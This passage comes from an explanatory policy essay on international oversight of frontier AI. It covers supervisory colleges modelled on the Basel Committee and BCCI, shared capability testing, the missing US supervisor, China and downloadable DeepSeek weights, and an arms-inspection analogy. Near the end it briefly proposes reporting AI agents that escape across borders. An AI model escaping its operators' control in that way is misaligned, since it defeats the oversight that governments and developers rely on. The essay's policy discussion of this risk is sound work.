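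Some checks require sharing very little information. A host could write a test, have the American supervisor run it with a neutral evaluator watching, and receive only the result. The host would learn whether the model could break into a certain kind of system, but not how Anthropic had trained it. This would work less well for an unexpected danger, because the host would not know what to test for.

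The lack of an American supervisor is a more immediate obstacle. An executive order used to require developers to report large training runs, but Washington has revoked it, as Ansari notes. A college of supervisors cannot give the Commerce Department's testers powers that Congress has withheld. The host supervisors could meet without the United States and share incident reports and test results. BCCI's college began similarly, as a substitute for a missing home supervisor, so the hosts should at least appoint one member to lead and set deadlines for acting on what they learn.

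China raises a different problem, because it has regulators but is not in the testing network. A college of supervisors for DeepSeek would need a Chinese home supervisor, and other governments might doubt that supervisor's independence or fear what it would learn from them. They could restrict DeepSeek's services in their own countries, but they could not restrict a model whose weights anyone can download.

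Still, rivals have inspected each other before. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the 1987 agreement that let the United States and the Soviet Union send inspectors to each other's missile sites. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Model weights are harder to track than missiles because a file can leave a building unseen. A first agreement with China could therefore be limited to reporting AI agents that escape across borders, which would not require either government to reveal its training methods.

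China was not on the Basel Committee in 1992. It joined in 2009, more than thirty years after the committee began its work. A college of willing countries could likewise start without China and leave a place for it, though AI may develop too quickly for them to wait that long for China to join.
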